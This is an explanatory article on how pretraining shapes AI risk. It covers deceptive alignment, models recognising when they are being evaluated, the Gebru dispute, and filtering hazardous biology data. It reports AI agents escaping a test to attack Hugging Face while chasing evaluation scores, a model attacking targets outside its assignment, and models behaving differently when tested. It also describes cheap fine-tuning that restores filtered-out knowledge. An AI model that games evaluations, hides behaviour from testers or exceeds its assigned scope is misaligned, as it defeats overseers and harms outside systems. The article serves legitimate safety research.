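| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |

Search improves the total by 0.25% with ten situations and by 25% with a hundred. The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, but text from the whole web is about as varied as training data can be. Hubinger and colleagues added that because people pursue goals, a system may need the machinery for pursuing goals to predict them well, and training could put that machinery to other uses.

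The most worrying case is deceptive alignment. A system with the wrong goal and enough understanding of its situation would behave well during training, because developers would change it if it behaved badly. Developers then couldn't use good results in training to predict what it would do later. Hubinger and colleagues said that the systems of 2019 were not dangerous in this way, and that nobody knew whether future ones would be.

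By 2023 Hubinger was at Anthropic and had become more optimistic about pretraining itself. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) thought it "relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents". Deception is favoured when the intended goal is complicated, such as "satisfy human preferences", because a network can more easily acquire a simpler goal and work out what the developers want when it needs to. Predicting the next token is a very simple goal for a network that already has a good model of the world. It also concerns only the next token, so planning for the distant future brings no direct benefit. They expected more danger from reinforcement learning, which could turn a model's ability to predict goal-directed people into goal-directed behaviour of its own.

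They also saw a danger in a perfectly honest predictor. Suppose a user asks for the text of a scientific paper far beyond anything people have written. The model has to predict who would write it. If it assigns a probability of one in a million to a human writing such a paper and one in 100,000 to a hostile AI writing one, the AI is ten times as likely to be the author. The model will then predict what a hostile AI would write, and the user may follow the instructions in that text.

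On a rival view, a base model has no aims at all. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the model, which it calls a simulator, from the characters it plays. A character can have goals in the sense that Hamlet does, but the simulator "has no agency of its own" and holds no beliefs or preferences. On this view, a model that writes a threatening reply is only playing a threatening character.

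Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, give a similar account of chat assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. As evidence, they report that when they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal. But an AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, so a model predicting how a scheming AI would talk might well mention paperclips.

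If the account is right, text about AI should change how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, half of them at the research group Geodesic, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on four versions of the same corpus. They then presented situations such as designing a successor model, and offered a choice between an action that developers would want and one that served the AI's own interests. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

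| Pretraining text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. They described situations like those in the article questions, which partly explains the low score on those questions. But the improvement also appeared on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. After identical post-training, and with both models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which the simplest version of the theory would not predict.

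Choosing between two written answers is very different from making a real decision, and these models were small. Still, the results are more consistent with pretraining teaching a model to play characters than with it producing one hidden agent. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that plays a scheming AI while controlling a computer can do as much damage as a model that has such goals of its own.

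Marks and colleagues do not claim that characters explain all of a model's behaviour. Networks with no pretraining have learned to play superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character to imitate. They are unsure how far this applies to language models, and think the answer may change as developers do more reinforcement learning.

### Recognising training and testing

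Deceptive alignment requires a model to work out that it is in training, as does any plan to pass a safety test and act differently afterwards. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues asked whether scaling could produce this ability as a by-product. They worked at several universities and research groups, and one, Daniel Kokotajlo, was at OpenAI.

"Taken out of context" defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realises that he may be Brad Pitt. Pretraining data includes papers, code and social media posts that describe how labs test their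 models, and a model could use these descriptions to recognise a test it has never taken.

The experiment tested one necessary skill, acting on a fact from training that the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One document might say that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The researchers then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. To succeed, a model had to combine the two facts and answer in German, without having seen an example or written out any reasoning first.

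The models failed completely when trained on one version of each description. When trained on 300 paraphrases of each, they often succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot, and sometimes if it named only the company. Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families. The web describes well-known facts in hundreds of different ways, which makes the need for paraphrases less of a limitation.

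None of this shows that pretraining makes a model aware of its own situation. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning, and thought that base models like GPT-3 had at best weak awareness. This awareness may also develop slowly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* pointed out that knowing that it is a language model hardly helps a network predict a recipe or a court ruling, although it might eventually help with text about AI labs or text written by earlier models.

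Researchers have since measured the ability more directly. According to the survey *AI Awareness* (2025), they look mainly at whether a model can tell training, testing and ordinary use apart, whether it notices risks around it, and whether it adapts its behaviour. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes one of the larger tests, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has seven types of task and over 13,000 questions. Laine and colleagues published the dataset in 2024 and found that every model they tried beat chance, but even the best fell well short of people on some tasks. Chat models did better than the base models they came from, even though they knew no more about the world. Post-training therefore seems to add a good deal of self-knowledge, perhaps simply because developers teach chat models to say what they are.

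*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 conversations to test whether models could tell evaluations from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

An experiment described by Marks and colleagues connects this to behaviour. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these notes both when it was told it was being evaluated and when it could infer this from context. The researchers trained in this harmless behaviour deliberately, but a safety test would miss a harmful habit that appeared only outside evaluations. Of the arguments that seemed most speculative when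 researchers made them, this one has held up best. It is still unclear whether pretraining alone would produce such behaviour.

### Bias, cost and undocumented data

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to large models for reasons unrelated to future systems. Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team when they wrote the paper, which Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

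"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first argues that web text leaves many people underrepresented. GPT-2's corpus came from links on Reddit, where a 2016 survey had found that about two thirds of American users were men and nearly as many were under 30. Collecting more text from such sources does not add the people who are missing. Larger corpora are also harder to document, and the paper warns of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect data faster than they can describe it. The energy used in training contributes to climate change, which most harms poor communities that gain least from the models. The paper compares a language model to a parrot because the model strings together plausible words without reference to their meaning, and it warns that readers will supply a meaning themselves. It recommends weighing environmental harm and financial cost first, choosing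 and documenting data carefully, and pursuing research other than ever larger models.

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, replied in January 2021 that the paper was wrong to focus on model size. He argued that a small model trained on the same text would have the same biases, and that a large one could learn from carefully chosen text. He also thought the paper presented one side of a political argument as if it were settled. His point about size is strong, but size and documentation are connected in practice, because developers need trillions of tokens to train large models, too many for anyone to read.

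The evidence differs for each part of the argument, and evidence of bias was easy to find. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 associated 83% of 388 occupations more with men than with women. Post-training has since made such associations less visible in chat models, but may not have removed them from the base models.

On energy, the paper relied on an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one unusually large search for a better network design. Patterson and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, wrote in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that this estimate was 88 times too high for the search Google had actually run. They put GPT-3's training at 552 tonnes, about what 110 people emit in a year at the world average of five tonnes each. That is modest for a product with millions of users, but the largest recent runs have used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute,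 and chip efficiency has improved by far less.

The complaint about documentation has held up best, because even the Olmo 3 team, which published its whole corpus, relied on error-prone classifiers to learn what was in it.

### Gebru's exit from Google

The paper became famous before it was public. *Stochastic Parrots*, by Sánchez García and Gasser, reports that Gebru and three co-authors submitted it to a conference in October 2020. The next month, a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees.

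By Gebru's account, the company did not at first tell her who had objected or let her respond to the criticism. She offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained how it had reached the decision and agreed on a fair process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women at Google Brain, the company's AI research division, complaining about how Google treated women and minority staff. On 2 December a manager wrote that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and called parts of her email to the group inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

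Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in a message to staff that he later published. He wrote that the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models and their bias without mentioning recent gains in efficiency or recent work on reducing bias. He also wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone who had reviewed the paper, and that Google had declined them and respected her decision to leave.

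Some of this is a disagreement about words, since one side can see a conditional offer to resign as a resignation and the other as the start of a negotiation. The dispute over the review is more substantial. Google employees who supported Gebru published an analysis of internal records showing that reviewers received nearly half of all papers with a day's notice or less, so the company did not usually enforce the rule that Dean cited. Later estimates showed that his criticism of the energy figures had some merit, but authors can normally fix such omissions in revision. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused but did not say that the decision was wrong.

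In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out in March, and UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) called it the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of these models. The affair does not settle whether the paper's claims are right, but researchers at other labs learned from it that they could lose their jobs for criticising their company's main line of work, so public criticism may not reflect all the criticism inside labs.

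### Pretraining, post-training and tools

Bias and undocumented data come directly from the pretraining corpus. The other dangers depend on finished systems, which by 2026 had gone through heavy post-training and could run programs, search the web and work for hours without help. This makes it hard to say how much of the danger comes from pretraining.

OpenAI's cyber ratings apply to the finished system. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, a model reached the Critical level if, with tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

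The timing suggests that pretraining played a part. The steep fall in loss that Mowshowitz sees in OpenAI's figures began with GPT-5.3, the generation that reached High. But post-training and tools were also improving, and Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 shows how much post-training can improve a model when loss hardly changes.

What a model can learn in post-training also depends on its pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A batch of 64 independent attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one success if the model's success rate is 1%, but only a 0.6% chance if the rate is 0.01%. Better pretraining can therefore make a task learnable in post-training even while the base model still fails at it nearly every time, and a test of the base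 model alone would suggest that it was harmless.

An attack on Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models and datasets, shows how these risks can combine. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents, which are models that act through tools, on cyber tasks when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

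METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers. The episode is relevant to several of the older arguments because the agents had the skills to break into a real company, recognised that they were in a test, and pursued a high score in ways their developers had not intended. It looks more like the maze program heading for red furniture that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 than like the secret long-term plan they feared.

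Pretraining probably supplied most of what the agents knew about networks and software. Their interest in scores is more likely to have come from reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores directly. OpenAI responded in August by pausing that kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release. The tools and the faulty isolation allowed the models to act on a bad tendency and break in. Without a way to run code or reach the internet, they could only have described an attack.

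Later tests suggest that the tendency was more than a single accident. The UK AI Security Institute gave an early version of Astra a simulated task with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. The comparison doesn't show which stage of training caused the difference, because the two models differ in all of them. Finding out would require running the same test on Astra's base model and on versions with different post-training.

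On present evidence, pretraining determines much of what a system can do, while post-training has more influence on what it tends to do. Developers can redo post-training fairly cheaply, and so can anyone else who obtains the model's parameters, so a base model with dangerous knowledge remains a risk even if its developer has trained the released version to behave well.

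## Removing dangerous material from the corpus

Post-training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's parameters, so some researchers try to keep the model from learning it at all. They remove dangerous material from the corpus with much the same tools that developers use for quality filtering. They also compare each filtered model with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which shows how much hazardous knowledge comes from hazardous text.

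O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest public accounts of removing dangerous material from a pretraining corpus in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute or at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They focused mainly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and so cannot recall them or monitor how people use them.

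### From a topic to a filter

To define what their filter should remove, O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 biology papers in WMDP, an existing benchmark whose creators had chosen the papers as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They used a language model to pick out technical terms from 15,231 of these papers. They then compared the papers with others on general biology and kept a term only if the WMDP papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. That left 6,178 terms.

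A program searched about 410 million web documents and flagged the 8.42% that contained at least two of its search terms. The strictest filter deleted all of these. A less strict one passed them to a classifier, which read each document in chunks and kept the documents it judged safe. Even the version of the pipeline that used the most compute added only 0.83% to the compute for training, because the classifier read only the flagged documents.

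The team then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to match the unfiltered model's token count, so shorter training could not explain a lower score.

### What the filtered models lost

WMDP's biology questions have four options each, so guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, they showed the model only the question and compared the probabilities it gave to the four answers.

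| Filter | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords in pretraining, keywords and classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden but still scored about ten points above chance when the options were shown, though part of that margin may be skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering made little difference to scores on the general tests, which covered exam questions, common sense and reading. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word.

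In this field, most of the specialised knowledge came from specialised text, and the models could not work it out from the rest of the web. But the models were weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of biology questions. A stronger model might infer more from what a filter leaves behind.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

The keyword filter also deleted a lot of ordinary science. Its list included "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", and it removed any page containing at least two of the listed terms.

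Take a corpus of 410 million documents and suppose that one in 1,000 is hazardous. (Nobody knows the real share.) In the team's own tests, the keywords caught about 98% of the targeted documents. If they also flag 8.3% of the harmless ones, they flag 8.4% of the corpus, as the real filter did. Now add an imaginary classifier that rechecks every flagged document, clearing 90% of the harmless ones but also, by mistake, 10% of the hazardous ones:

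| Documents | Keywords only | Keywords, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, removed | 401,800 | 361,620 |
| Hazardous, left in | 8,200 | 48,380 |
| Harmless, removed | 34.0 million | 3.4 million |
| Hazardous share of everything removed | 1.2% | 9.6% |

The keywords remove about 85 harmless documents for every hazardous one. The classifier keeps over 30 million harmless documents that the keywords would remove, but it misses almost six times as many hazardous ones as the keywords do. Better classifiers would improve both figures, but harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to one in this example, so even a low false positive rate removes more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

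The harm from the remaining 8,200 documents is harder to estimate. Souly, Rando and colleagues needed only about 250 planted documents to teach a model an unwanted behavior, but those documents all taught the same simple behavior. Berglund and colleagues' models often had to be trained on hundreds of paraphrases of a fact before they could act on it, which suggests that a fact mentioned only once or twice in the surviving documents may do little harm. The Deep Ignorance results also support this. Using the classifier in both stages of training kept many documents that keyword filtering alone would have removed, yet the average score on the two biothreat tests was 30.5%, compared with 29.9% for keywords alone.

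### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues reported a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The experiment had a broader target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a model write harmful and harmless examples, then compared six methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag, did best, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they chose a far smaller fine-tuned model that did almost as well.

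The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. By the same measure, the keyword filter in Deep Ignorance removed 42% of the accuracy above chance when the answer options were shown and all of it when they were hidden. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general exam questions, code or prose. When they made the filter stricter, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology declined first.

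When Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet recheck the documents that the small model had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the score on harmful questions rose slightly. They suspect that the invented test documents were unlike real web pages. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's test scores alone and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

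An article about greenhouse farming may mention a disease in a single sentence, and a document filter must keep or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026), the latter of whom was first author of the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers, removed only the unwanted tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

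Their classifier labeled each token based on the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. They compared two treatments. In loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, both treatments reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did, and removal had the stronger effect.

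To measure that effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. To match their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it would need 1/7,000 of the compute with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. They trained all their models at the Chinchilla ratio, where compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the equivalent unfiltered models would have roughly 21 million parameters (1.8 billion/√7,000) and 330 million parameters, respectively. The 1.8-billion-parameter model scored near chance on two medical exams and, in one free answer, described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

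Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster at medicine as they grew. That is encouraging, since frontier models are far larger than these. But the 7,000 figure is shaky. The smallest model would have used about 1/870 of the largest one's compute, so the estimate seems to extrapolate below the smallest model trained.

Some researchers worried that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. After token removal, the largest model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more of the other questions. After document filtering, it refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that models easily recognise unfamiliar tokens. The same models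 were worse at telling two filtered subjects apart, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer could not easily permit one and refuse the other.

### How much training restores the knowledge

Someone who has downloaded a filtered model can fine-tune it on the missing material. Fine-tuning usually defeats post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the WMDP papers, going through the whole collection twice, and report that filtering resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They also fine-tuned models on harmless text from Wikipedia. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but did not bring back the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

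Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage. For their largest model, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many.

305 million tokens is a small amount, about one 1,800th of the text the Deep Ignorance models trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) say in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that fine-tuning of that length would cost less than $100 in rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, but argue that good data would be harder to obtain than the computing power. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

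In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published a study of protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein as other models learn to predict words. Biologists use these models to design proteins, but a malicious user might try to improve a virus with one. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a free public database of proteins, with and without viral proteins.

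One test measured how well a model ranks mutations by their effect, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match with laboratory results. From the smallest to the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when they were filtered out. The gain on other proteins was the same either way, so the filtering was selective. Its effect again increased with model size.

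The removal was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. This took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the largest model, or just under $80. Larger models needed more compute; at 650 million parameters, the figure was about 4–5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If compute kept rising roughly in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested would cost several thousand dollars, still a small sum for an organised group. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested sizes from a single run at each, and the tests measured prediction, not the ability to make a dangerous virus.

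These results suggest that filtering would only delay attackers who have the parameters and the right data. Most of the models' skill with a family of viruses depended on data from that family, so Maiwald and colleagues think controlling access to such data could work better than filtering alone.

### Where filtering does not help

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put the summary of a relevant paper in the prompt, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that supplied relevant information.

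This matters for agents that search the web, although a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running its own model could even benefit, by leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the parameters and giving only trusted scientists access to a database that supplies it. This would restore some of the legitimate science that a strict filter removes.

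Filtering has worked less well on behaviour than on facts. Other researchers removed toxic text from the corpus and found that, after safety training, the models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources. But a model needs no special facts to insult someone or go along with a harmful request, and it can learn such behaviour from ordinary text. It may even need bad examples to learn what to avoid.

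The skills used to attack computers may also be hard to remove. None of these experiments tried to remove them, and writing or repairing a program takes much the same knowledge as finding a flaw in it. A developer that wants a good coding model can hardly delete that knowledge.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

If bad behaviour is hard to filter out, developers can instead add text that shows good behaviour. Tice and colleagues tried both approaches with the text about AI in their corpus. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, even though their filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Combining the two worked about as well as adding documents alone.

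Language models wrote the added documents as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and stories, with around 2,800 for each scenario in one set of test questions. Many described an AI that considered a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers, and decided against it. The filtered corpus contained hardly any text about such situations, and Tice and colleagues think this explains why the model trained on it made worse choices.

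The examples worked almost as well when they were added late in training. After post-training, a model trained on good examples throughout did only two percentage points better than one trained on about a tenth as many in the last 1% of base training. A lab could therefore try the method on an existing base model without paying for another pretraining run.

The loss of ability was not negligible, though Tice and colleagues describe it as minimal. The average across seven benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model with examples throughout scored 55%, while the ordinary one scored 66%. The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much of this was chance.

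The added documents also did not prevent a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, from misbehaving much more widely, as such fine-tuning can cause. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which frontier labs rely on heavily and which probably contributed to the score-seeking in the Hugging Face attack. It is unknown whether the effect of good examples in pretraining would survive that kind of training.

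It may still make sense to filter out particular details about AI. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that explain how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers. Tice and colleagues more narrowly suggest filtering descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which might help a model recognise when it is being watched.

### What developers say they do

Companies have had growing reason to filter their training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

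In the document that accompanied its open-weight model of August 2025, OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity (quoted in Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Anthropic presented its own filtering work that month as an experiment.

O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no frontier developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that labs keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. This makes their filters hard to judge, because the same sentence in a safety document could describe a filter that removes nearly all of a subject or one that, like Anthropic's, reduces a model's above-chance knowledge of it by a third.

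According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved Evo 2's abilities with viruses by fine-tuning it on some of the missing genomes.

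## Why safety-minded researchers chose to scale

Most research on filtering dates from 2025 and 2026, years after OpenAI and its rivals began training models on thousands of chips. Some of the people who led that scaling were already worried about its consequences. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and worked on safety there. On his website, he says he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI later used to make InstructGPT.

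### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei came to believe in scaling while working on speech recognition. At Baidu, a Chinese search company that hired him in 2014, he added layers to a network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and saw very consistent patterns in the results. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that he first assumed this was peculiar to speech. He then saw the same thing in robotics and in programs that played the video game Dota.

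He wrote up the general idea in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described in a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). In the memo, he claimed that clever new methods matter very little and listed seven things that do matter. Four are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is a training goal that a system can keep getting better at, such as predicting the next token. The last two concern keeping the calculations numerically stable. Amodei dates the idea to 2017 but recalls that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the memo, which would put the memo in mid-2018.

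The memo was not specifically about language models. Amodei became convinced of their importance because GPT-1, which was trained only to predict text, needed just a little more training to do quite different tasks. GPT-2 then seemed to confirm the memo's claim about breadth. It was trained on web pages and generalised well to other kinds of text, unlike GPT-1, which was trained on books. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers, although it had never been trained on that exact task. Even so, he thought in 2019 that scaling had only about a 50% chance of going all the way.

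He did not expect scale to make a system safe. He told Patel that predicting text teaches a model facts about the world but does not determine what it should value. Developers would have to supply the values in some other way.

### A model that could learn from feedback

In 2017 a team that included Amodei, Paul Christiano and Tom Brown taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. People compared pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. The method needed human judgments on less than 1% of the program's behaviour.

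Amodei wanted to try the method on language because a backflip raises no difficult questions of value. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, who recounts this period in *Empire of AI* (2025), that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". GPT-1 was too weak, so Alec Radford, its creator, collected a larger and more varied dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of bigger models, ending with GPT-2.

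GPT-2 was thus partly a safety project, and its success changed the project's purpose. According to Hao, Amodei began to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Meanwhile, OpenAI's robotics team was making slow, expensive progress with a mechanical hand.

### The decision to train GPT-3

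OpenAI had just warned the public that GPT-2 could be misused, and a larger model might be more dangerous. Hao reports that Amodei still argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed.

Bill Gates had been the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI. In April 2019, a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer some questions. It impressed him just enough for a $1 billion deal to go through. The deal included a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for one model.

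At the time, people in the field considered a few dozen chips a lot. If a V100 runs at a fifth of its peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10,000 of them could do GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP in about 15 days, while 36 would take 11 years. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), the project received 50 to 60% of OpenAI's computing power and cost tens of millions of dollars.

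Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that the plan would work. Others thought scaling in smaller steps would be more scientific and more predictable. The case for smaller steps looks stronger in hindsight, because a model of intermediate size would have shown whether GPT-3's skill at arithmetic arrived gradually or suddenly. But training one would have delayed GPT-3 and used scarce compute, and OpenAI's leaders wanted speed.

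Some of OpenAI's leaders wanted to scale for reasons other than safety. According to Hao, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling transformers, co-founder Greg Brockman hoped to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available. OpenAI might well have trained GPT-3 even without a safety argument. But Amodei led the work, and he and others gave four reasons why someone worried about AI should want to scale it.

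### Would someone else have done it?

Amodei's team expected another company to scale language models soon if OpenAI did not. Their argument for scaling depends on how far behind the other companies were. If a rival would have trained a similar model six months later, holding back would have gained six months and left the lead to people who might care less about safety. If no rival would have done so for five years, holding back would have given researchers and governments a lot of time.

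Hao concludes that OpenAI's competitors were far behind. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, but the company mostly sat on the discovery, in Big Technology's words. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean urged Google's AI researchers to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from its researchers. Chinese companies treated large models as one project among many. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for.

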